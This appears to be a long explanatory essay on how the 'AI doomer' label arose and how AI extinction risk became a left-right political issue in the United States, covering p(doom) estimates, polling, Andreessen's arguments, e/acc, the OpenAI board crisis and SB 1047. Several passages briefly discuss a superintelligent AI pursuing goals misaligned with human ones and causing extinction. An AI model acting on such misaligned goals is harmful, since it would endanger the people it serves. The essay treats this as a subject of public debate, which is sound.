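# The "AI Doomer" Label and the Framing of AI Risk as a Left-Right Issue

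## What "doomer" means and how an issue becomes partisan

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who takes seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster. On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote that those who say AI will destroy the world, and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood, "are the same people" who had said climate change would end the world (full post in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he was pushing back against the heads of three AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, who had called for more government oversight.

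The post treats a fear of extinction, a local planning dispute and a position on climate policy as the concerns of one camp, and places that camp among Trump's opponents. Polling can partly answer whether such a camp exists. The answer also depends on what "doomer" means, because the people disparaged as doomers do not share one belief.

### Three beliefs under one name

A person can be called a doomer just for believing that AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. Much of the industry holds this view. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent people usually put the odds well below 50 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists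 several estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could fall short of extinction.

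Insiders call such a number p(doom), the probability of doom. It is a best guess, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method exists for working it out. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include lesser catastrophes, so two people who both say 20 per cent may have different futures in mind. Within the field, 10 per cent can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent, but people outside it may take the figure as a literal risk, one at which almost nobody would board a plane.

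Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, holds the much stronger view that building machines far more intelligent than humans would probably cause human extinction. He thinks people should try to prevent this even though they will probably fail. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* reserves "doomer" for people like him, an "extreme subset" of those who worry about extinction, though few people use the word so carefully.

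"Doomer" can also mean a fatalist, someone who believes that catastrophe is certain or that fighting it is pointless. Merriam-Webster similarly defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes nothing can be done, and gives AI and the climate as examples. Climate politics has such people, and other campaigners complain about them, but they are rare in the debate over AI. Even Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic of the well-known figures, has campaigned for an international halt to the technology, which a fatalist would have little reason to do.

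Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, proposed a scale to replace the word "doomer". A person who puts the risk below 2 per cent would be a "fractionalist", from 2 to 20 per cent "wary", from 20 to 80 per cent "alarmed" and above that "grim". The terms did not catch on. Bensinger also wanted separate names for views about what to do, since people who agree on the risk can disagree about policy. Amodei, who puts the risk at 25 per cent, runs a company that builds the technology, while someone else with the same estimate might want to ban it.

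People also use "doomer" outside the debate about extinction, for those who expect AI to take artists' jobs, fear for children's safety, or object to data centres' use of water and power. A few even apply it to people who think AI will never matter much, which is nearly the opposite of the original fear.

All this makes it easy to answer one view and appear to have answered another. Townhall's *Democratic Socialism Doomerism* (2026), a column by Chris Talgo of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the dictionary's fatalist definition and then applies the word to candidates for Congress. Angie Nixon in Florida wanted no new data centres until federal guardrails exist. Brad Lander in New York had said that without serious protections and a moratorium on data centres there was a "non-negligible chance" that AI could lead to human extinction. Lander's claim is far from fatalism,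 because he treats extinction as a possibility and names a remedy. Talgo replies that the dire climate predictions never came true and that closed-loop cooling has solved the data centres' water problem. The first point might count against someone who predicts certain catastrophe, and the second might reassure a neighbour worried about the water supply, but neither addresses Lander's claim.

Talgo also complains, fairly, that the other side conflates data centres with extinction, and Lander's sentence does link them. The two are related because a halt to data centres would slow the training of larger models, but a voter who dislikes a nearby data centre does not necessarily accept a theory about superhuman machines.

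RedState's *Trump* (2026), a column on another conservative site, similarly argues that things almost never turn out as badly as the "more strident" voices claim. That is a decent rule of thumb against someone who says disaster is certain. It is much less useful against an estimate of 10 per cent, because a person who gives that estimate also expects the disaster not to happen. If ten unrelated dangers each carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, on average only one will lead to catastrophe. A long run of false alarms could show that a forecaster sets the odds too high, but judging that requires the forecaster's record on comparable questions, which neither column supplies.

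People who warn about AI risk can also conflate different positions. For example, a campaigner for an immediate worldwide halt may cite the signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk as support, though they agreed only that the risk should be a priority.

### The main groups

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models, and some of their leaders also warn about these models. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the work on AI risk. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, notes that rivals deride EA's members as "AI Doomers".

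Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and often go by "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. The tech right consists of technology investors and executives allied with the Trump administration, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Like the accelerationists, it wants fast development and light regulation, but it adds the nationalist argument that the United States must stay ahead of China. The populist right belongs to the same coalition but distrusts technology companies. Its best-known figures, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, talk about lost jobs, child safety and the technology industry's political power.

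These groups do not divide neatly into left and right, and neither do the industry's other critics. AI ethics researchers, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, focus on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring systems and mass surveillance. Their politics tend towards social justice, but some of them consider talk of extinction a distraction.

### How an issue becomes partisan

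Political scientists have a fairly well-developed account of how a nonpartisan issue becomes partisan, and they have studied climate change closely. In their account, the division begins with leaders. Deborah Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, recalls that the US Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 with no votes against. When Congress took up further amendments in 1990, the Republican senator Mitch McConnell voted for them and Jim Inhofe, then a Republican in the House, cosponsored them. During the 1990s, conservatives organised against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and attacked both its cost and the science behind it. McConnell later set out to rein in the federal environmental regulator as majority leader. In 2015 Inhofe, by then a senator, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea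 of global warming.

Voters who will never read a climate paper then learn from the news which position each party takes. Partisan outlets and social networks give them mostly one side's version. Guber argues that even balanced coverage can harden opinion, because people with firm convictions pick out the parts that suit them.

A party's supporters take sides after its leaders do. A signal from those leaders about what position to take is called a party cue. Following one is often a reasonable shortcut, since few people have the time or training to judge a complicated technical question and most have some idea whom they trust. The political scientist John Zaller, whose work Guber draws on, argued that when leaders agree, the public responds without much regard to ideology, and that when leaders split along party lines, the public does too. Surveys from around the time of the 1997 Kyoto debate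 fit this well. Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that overall opinion had barely moved, but that citizens had begun to divide according to the leaders they trusted, especially citizens who knew little about the subject. By 2015, 89 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans told the pollster Gallup that global warming would happen within their lifetime.

The order of events alone does not prove that leaders caused the split, because conservatives might simply distrust scientists. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested that idea by comparing climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but attention to the news made no difference to their beliefs about evolution. That pattern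 fits the influence of political rhetoric, which was plentiful on climate, and would not result from a general distrust of science.

Cues from party leaders can also push the other party's voters away. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Because other causes could explain these correlations, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, which again pointed to a backlash against the other side's leaders. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, concludes that Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed. If public opinion on AI works the same way, a Democratic senator's warning could make some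 Republicans less concerned about AI, even if no Republican leader comments on it.

It is uncertain whether AI works the same way. A party's cue is clearest when its leaders agree, and Republican leaders disagree on AI. Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?* reports that prominent Republican governors have called for slowing down while Trump presses ahead.

### Gaps, polarisation and how much people care

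A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each party's supporters who hold a view. In a New York Times/Siena poll of likely voters in September 2026, reported in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Faces Huge MAGA Backlash* (2026), 75 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans opposed the construction of AI data centres. That 28-point gap is real, but nearly half of Republicans agreed with most Democrats. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites the Republican figure against Trump's claim that the backlash is a Democratic hoax.

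Polarisation here means the growth of such a gap over time. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, distinguish this process from polarisation as a state, which is how far apart opinions are at a given time. A single poll cannot show a change over time. If Republican opposition to data centres fell to 30 per cent while Democratic opposition stayed the same, the gap would widen to 45 points, which would be polarisation. National averages can hide the change. Guber reports that the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming was about the same in 2016 as in 1989, although the parties had moved far apart in between.

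DiMaggio and colleagues add that two groups are likely to come into conflict when they differ from each other and each agrees internally, because a divided group has no shared position for anyone to represent. This condition matters for AI because Republicans in the September poll were divided on data centres, splitting 49 to 47 in favour.

People can also agree on an issue but differ in how much they care about it, which political scientists call the issue's salience. Support for environmental protection in the 1970s was, in Guber's phrase, "far wider than it was deep". Nearly everyone favoured clean air, but few had considered the cost. Once public attention moved on, politicians had less reason to listen to their constituents and went back to following their party factions. If 70 per cent of each party's voters favoured safety tests for AI models, there would be no partisan gap in support.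 But if only one party's voters would change their vote over the issue, the other party's leaders could still oppose the tests with little risk of losing votes.

### What a label does in an argument

Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that "doomer" is "basically a group signifier". People who use it identify themselves as accelerationists and place the target in the opposing group. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies the AI safety community, had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. The label shifts attention from the claim, such as whether the chance of extinction is near 10 per cent, to what sort of people make it and who is behind them. In 2026, technology leaders treated critics of data centres the same way, suggesting that China, or perhaps socialists, stood behind their movement. A complaint about electricity bills can be checked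 against the bills, though a foreign power may well amplify it.

When the person who warns about AI runs an AI company, critics usually allege regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage and against smaller rivals. A large company can absorb a safety test that costs millions of dollars, but a start-up may not survive it, so the large company can gain from a rule that also burdens it. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher at Mozilla, told TechTarget that worries about AI safety are typically genuine, but that the rhetoric "becomes very self-serving" when it steers money towards the people who voice it. Such a motive is a good reason to check a claim against evidence from people who do not share the motive, but not to dismiss the claim without checking.

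Green was describing a quarrel among technologists. If "doomer" becomes tied to a party, it can serve as a party cue. A voter who hears that doomers are Democrats can then take a side without learning how likely doomers think an AI catastrophe is.

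## Up to January 2025: from internet slang to party platforms

"Doomer" began as slang on web forums in the mid-2000s for people who expected world oil production to peak and industrial society to collapse soon afterwards. Some called themselves doomers. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian, ran a website that encouraged readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers, recommended a positive attitude.

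The word became associated with resignation later, in September 2018, when a cartoon "doomer" appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users were drawing a family of characters with names modelled on "boomer". He was a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay introduced the word to people who had never seen the cartoon. By 2020 the BBC was reporting on self-described "climate doomers". Their closest thing to a manifesto was a paper by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, who thought it was too late to prevent a breakdown of civilisation.

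The climate scientist Michael Mann, who wanted governments to do more about climate change, attacked Bendell's paper because he thought it would lead to the same inaction as denial. In the debate over AI, people who use "doomer" as an insult tend to want governments to do less.

### The word reaches AI

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, the online forum he founded, that humanity's survival was unattainable and that MIRI would now help people die with slightly more dignity. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) notes that he was serious despite the April Fools' Day date, as his colleague Bensinger confirmed. A year later, in Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs.

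The label was in use on the same forum at around this time. In a thread called *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*, which seems to date from that April, a commenter complained that "the AI doomer side" mixed a lot of mathematics with a lot of handwaving. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people at most mental work.)

By March 2023, people who were themselves worried about AI were using "doomer" to describe the most pessimistic among them. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, listed estimates of the risk of extinction from within his community: 2 per cent from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, about 30 per cent from the average person working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and more than 90 per cent from Yudkowsky. Later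 that month, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that alignment research was badly off track, but that he was not "an Eliezer-style doomer" because he thought the problem was solvable.

The hostile use reached the press within weeks. In April 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and *Technopanic*'s first author, published *The AI Doomers' Playbook* in Techdirt, accusing prestigious newspapers of tabloid-style scaremongering. Her examples included a New York Times article by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two technology critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They feared that AI would swallow human culture and leave people living among machine-made illusions, whereas Yudkowsky claimed that everyone would die. In July the New York Times profiled Anthropic under a headline that placed the company at the "white-hot center" of AI doomerism.

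### A name that few of its owners wanted

The people called "doomers" argued about the word that same year. One of them urged the others in a post on the forum to drop it. He mainly objected that "doomer" turns a belief, which a person holds on the evidence and can revise, into a kind of person. People tend to share the views of those around them, he argued, so naming one group also creates an opposing group, and the question becomes which tribe someone belongs to. He added that outsiders had chosen the name, that it sounded like "boomer", and that nobody agreed on its meaning. He had assumed it meant someone who put the odds of disaster above 80 per cent, but people he asked at a party gave various other definitions. He suggested "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned", or simply spelling out the belief.

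Several commenters replied that they had no better name for a movement that was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on political advocacy. The movement had called itself "AI safety", but Yudkowsky now considered that term lost to people with milder academic concerns and preferred "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone else would say. "AI pessimist" would also describe Timnit Gebru, who is fiercely critical of the whole idea of doom. One commenter concluded that he had to be either inaccurate or rude, and chose to be rude. Another thought that the tribalism came from the way social media works and that changing the vocabulary would not cure it. One participant remembered name-calling in the other direction, a meme about "AI Risk Deniers" that echoed "climate deniers" and had enraged a prominent sceptic.

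A few people did adopt the word, though they were much less attached to it than Chefurka was. Staff at some Berkeley organisations that work on AI risk used it among themselves as neutral shorthand for a set of views, and others adopted it half-jokingly after an opponent had used it against them.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

On 6 June 2023, a week after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk, Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a long reply to people worried about AI. The essay contains most of the arguments that the tech right later made in Washington.

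Andreessen begins by arguing that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, by which he means a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. He grants that some technologies did turn out badly and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. But he objects that a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

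He then asks who gains from the panic, borrowing an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, the ban suited both Baptists, who sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers, who made fortunes selling illegal liquor. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the true believers in existential risk from AI. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and from open-source software that anyone can copy. The Baptists' moral case helps the bootleggers get the law they want. He cites the banking reforms of 2010, which were supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew much larger afterwards.

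This argument is about what regulation will do, and Andreessen says it holds "even when the Baptists are right", so even someone convinced of existential risk has reason to take it seriously. It has no bearing on whether the risk is real, which he addresses separately. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, it is not alive, evolution has not bred it to compete, and it will no more develop desires than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, arguing that its believers cannot say what would prove them wrong.

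Andreessen's toaster comparison does not settle much, because a machine need not be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program works reliably towards checkmate, and treating it as if it wanted to win helps a player predict its moves. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, had written two months earlier that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous because it had become "competent, with goals misaligned with ours", whether or not it was conscious. Andreessen's demand for a test is fairer, since in 2023 those who warned of extinction had not agreed on a threshold at which they would say the danger had arrived or passed. But he didn't propose a test of his own view either, though he was quite certain of it.

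Andreessen considers the fear unscientific, so he looks for other explanations of it. He suggests that some of the scientists confess guilt to claim credit for something momentous. Others, he says, work as AI safety experts or ethicists and "are paid to be doomers". The rest belong to what he calls an apocalypse cult, which has drawn in wealthy donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was a large donor to effective altruist causes. Andreessen's own motives can be questioned too, since his firm invests in the start-ups that he wants to protect from regulation.

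Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links behind the charge that some critics earn a living by attacking AI. It led to a Stanford University project whose researchers had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern, which made it weak evidence for the charge. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" early in the essay, where he promises every child a tutor, but describes it as mere code when he discusses its dangers.

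In the version on the website of Andreessen's firm, a16z, the essay becomes political when it discusses lesser harms. He uses "doomer" both for people who fear hate speech and misinformation and for people who fear that automation will destroy jobs. He connects the first group with the fight over content moderation on social media. The same American coastal elites who pressed social networks to censor users, he writes, are now a small group of "partisan social engineers" who want to decide what AI may say.

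To make the connection, he claims that "AI alignment" is the term used by people who worry about such social harms. In fact, people who feared extinction had long used the term for their own work. The mistake helps his case, because readers who resented Facebook's moderators could now see research on keeping control of powerful machines as another form of moderation. His argument places worry about AI on one side of politics two years before the White House did.

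He agrees with one of the usual warnings, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but answers that their crimes are already illegal and that AI can also strengthen defences. His greatest fear is that China will get ahead. He wants companies of every size to build AI as fast as they can, with no government protection from competition.

### Technopanic

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had already turned the first part of this argument into policy advice. In May 2023, its *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* advised lawmakers to "hit pause" on any new law aimed at generative AI until the last stage of what it called the tech panic cycle. This works well if the alarm is false, but if the alarm is warranted, lawmakers who follow the advice will act only when people have stopped paying attention.

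Weiss-Blatt and two colleagues, including Adam Thierer, gave the fullest account a year later. They take the word "technopanic" from a 2013 article by Thierer, who used it for intense public, political and academic responses to a new technology. A response can fit that definition without being mistaken, and they say plainly that AI can pose real threats. They object to a style of argument marked by talk of godlike machines and end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping state control, and silence about the downsides of such control. They fear that this rhetoric frightens lawmakers into rules that stop useful inventions. Yudkowsky's article in Time clearly fits their description, since he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

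They also sort the people who spread the panic by motive. In their account, some make a living by telling donors that superhuman AI will wipe people out and that all resources should go to preventing this, while company leaders use the panic as marketing, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The New York Times published its profile of Anthropic's anxious staff on the day the company launched a new chatbot. Marketing is a plausible reason for a chief executive to talk about extinction, but it is a poor explanation for the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who left a senior job at Google so that he could speak freely, or Yoshua Bengio, a computer science professor. The suspicion was not confined to one side of politics. In June 2024, the left-leaning Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) also accused people predicting extinction of championing the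 industry.

The people raising the alarm about AI, and their funders, also came from different political camps. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' examples of extreme rhetoric include one from Peggy Noonan, a conservative columnist and former speechwriter for Ronald Reagan, who compared developing AI to biting the apple in Eden and wanted a pause of several years. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, called for an indefinite ban to preserve economic security, in an article headed "We Must Declare Jihad against A.I." Elon Musk had been the main early funder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The institute later received a donation worth $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency developer. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction, got most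 of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Dustin Moskovitz, a large donor to the Democrats, set up with his wife Cari Tuna.

Another version of the argument rests on past predictions. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s some writers thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now holds 8 billion.

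Jacobs answers this kind of list well by asking whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would turn out badly, and where those people appear in the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old scares that Andreessen recommends. A list of failed warnings leaves out the doctors who were right about asbestos and leaded petrol. It also counts some warnings as failures even though people acted on them. The famines did not come, partly because plant breeders who took the danger seriously developed wheat and rice with much higher yields.

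### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, a movement opposed to people worried about AI risk, began on Twitter in 2022 among a small group of mostly anonymous users. They chose the name as a joke at the expense of effective altruism. The best known of them posted as "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Drawing on thermodynamics, he and his friends argued that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy. They said markets and technology continue the same process, so trying to slow it is both futile and wrong. They called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

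The physics probably doesn't support the ethics, because a process can be natural without being good for the people caught up in it. But e/acc was at least as much a mood as a theory, and investors and programmers who were tired of apologizing added "e/acc" to their profile names. Andreessen was one of them. In October 2023 he published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that named Beff Jezos among its patron saints and described markets as the most effective way to lift people out of poverty. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that such deaths were a form of murder. He also listed existential risk among the ideas he considered hostile to progress, alongside sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety, so the manifesto already grouped fear of AI with concern for the environment.

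Andreessen insisted that his philosophy was not political and that its followers came from both left and right. Meyer (2023) disputed the first claim in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer was right, since how far governments should restrain markets is a long-standing question in party politics. Andreessen was right about his followers at the time, because Silicon Valley still voted and donated mostly Democratic.

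### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

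Because OpenAI's board explained its actions so badly, many journalists and investors supplied their own account, describing a coup by doomers against people who wanted to build. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Emmett Shear, who served as interim chief for a few days, had earlier put the chance of doom at between 5 and 50 per cent, which seemed to confirm the story.

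Yet Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate reported in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, and that it had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The evidence for a coup by doomers is weak, although Toner and her colleagues may have cared more about honesty because they thought the technology was dangerous.

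The explanation came months later, after the story had already changed what "doomer" meant. The word had mainly described someone with an opinion about the future, but after that November it also suggested a faction that would wreck a company worth more than $80 billion if it got onto the board. Some people who favoured slowing AI down accepted this account. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that activists who feared AI had only ever managed to speed it up. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, who thought slower progress would give people time to learn from smaller disasters, put much of the blame on incompetent AI safety leaders and their "terribly executed attempt to oust Altman".

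### The parties take positions

President Joe Biden had signed the first major American policy on advanced AI a few weeks before the crisis, on 30 October 2023. His executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. No model then known had passed that threshold. The order also told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms, protect workers and consumers, and study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* mocked the concern about biological weapons, comparing such fears to the fear of witches that many educated people shared in the seventeenth century.

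In December 2023, while campaigning to return to office, Trump promised to cancel the order and to stop the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise to cancel the order, calling it dangerous and saying that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support AI rooted in free speech and human flourishing, according to the platform.

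This was the first time a national party had formally placed AI policy on the left-right scale. The complaint about free speech fits the order's sections on bias and discrimination much better than its safety tests, and it closely resembles Andreessen's complaint about social engineers. The platform contains nothing about extinction. Trump had told Fox Business in February 2024 that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, though he was thinking largely of faked videos. But the promise to repeal the order because of its left-wing ideas applied to the whole document, including the safety tests.

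In the same month, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who had both previously supported Democrats, endorsed Trump. Their reasons included AI policy, cryptocurrency rules and a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

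### California's SB 1047

California Democrats fought each other over an AI safety bill in 2024, a division that the party's national platform did not reflect. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and protect employees who reported dangers. If a developer broke these rules and its model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, the state's attorney general could have sued the developer.

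Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked the governor to veto it if it passed. Musk, who had endorsed Trump six weeks earlier, wrote that it was a tough call but that the state should probably pass it. The Democratic legislature passed it in August, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it on 29 September.

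The companies did not behave as Andreessen's theory predicts. The bill would have burdened the richest developers and left most start-ups alone, yet Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. "Bootleggers" hoping for a cartel would have had good reason to support the bill, although the three opponents may have preferred a weaker federal law. Andreessen's firm was among the bill's fiercest opponents and argued that it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers, who build on large models that others release.

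Weiss-Blatt saw the bill as a cautionary tale. Her Techdirt review of the year, *2024*, describes an AI panic that peaked and then declined, and argues that the doomers provoked the backlash by going too far. The veto partly supports this, because the bill's opponents did attack it as the work of doomers, but Newsom gave different reasons. He objected that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, so it might miss smaller ones used for risky tasks and give the public a false sense of security. He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. People took sides according to their views of the technology and their ties to the industry, and their positions had little to do with which party they voted for.

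### An issue still without sides

Some early AI users whom the statistician and political writer Nate Silver interviewed for a book expected AI to be a major point of conflict in the 2024 election. In the last week of January 2025, just after Trump repealed Biden's order, Silver wrote that it "pretty clearly wasn't", but he thought 2024 was probably the last election of which this would be true.

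Silver's own estimate of the chance of doom was in line with what he took to be the expert consensus, 5 to 10 per cent. He was most annoyed with the left. Some of the best-known people on the American left had not yet taken up AI catastrophe as a cause. Bernie Sanders had mentioned AI on Twitter only once, in passing, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had posted about it once, on faked images. Left-wing writers mostly dismissed the technology as hype because technology executives, whom they disapproved of, liked it. Silver told them they were neglecting a more serious argument, that AI might be both enormously powerful and harmful.

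Most of the AI experts Silver had spoken to were pleased that their subject had not become highly polarised. He had a low opinion of their political judgement and warned that Trump's election might soon polarise the subject.

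## 2025 to spring 2026: the White House and the charge that fear of AI is manufactured

On 11 February 2025, about two weeks after Silver's warning, Vice President JD Vance told a summit of governments and technology companies in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* notes that the United States also did not sign the summit's joint statement.

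*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) reports that Vance said his approach did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". But he also cast doubt on some of the people who raise such concerns, saying that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often come from companies that already lead the market. Governments, he said, should therefore ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the company requesting it. Investors liked this passage, and *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* (Harrison, 2025) praised it as a clear point about incentives. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* went further and took it as a sign that people were waking up to collusion between the top AI companies and the "Doomsayer" camp.

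In his speech, Vance made a shorter version of Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. It suited Trump's coalition because the tech right dislikes regulation and the populist right distrusts large technology companies. Vance named no company in the passage, but David Sacks soon did.

### May 2025: an "agenda"

Sacks, an early PayPal executive who became a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He also hosts the popular podcast All-In with three other investors, and he set out his case at length in its 31 May 2025 episode, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed. That week Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

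Sacks granted that AI carries real risks. But he said nobody could know anything as specific as Amodei's forecast, which he misremembered as the loss of half of all white-collar jobs within two years. He called the forecast an attempt to grab headlines. He thought Anthropic made a habit of this, first with biological weapons, then superintelligence and now jobs, and that the warnings served an "agenda".

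According to Sacks, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, funds many groups that are fronts for the same ideology. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed its grants, is married to Amodei's sister, a co-founder of Anthropic. Two of Biden's AI officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, had gone to work for the company. Sacks said that these people all wanted "global AI governance", by which he meant national and then international control of computing power, and that Biden had been putting it in place through his executive order and his limits on chip exports.

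The personal ties are real, and they are a good reason to ask whether Open Philanthropy's grantees criticise Anthropic as readily as they criticise its rivals, but they do not show that anyone is pretending to be afraid. Sacks himself said he thought these people believed their warnings "all the time", though they might time their press releases to suit fundraising. Most political movements also have sincere members who pay to spread their opinions and take government jobs when their side wins.

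His argument was weaker when he tied the network to "woke AI". His main example was a Google image generator that had produced a black George Washington. He blamed Biden's order for such results but offered no evidence that the order, or any effective altruist, had influenced Google's product.

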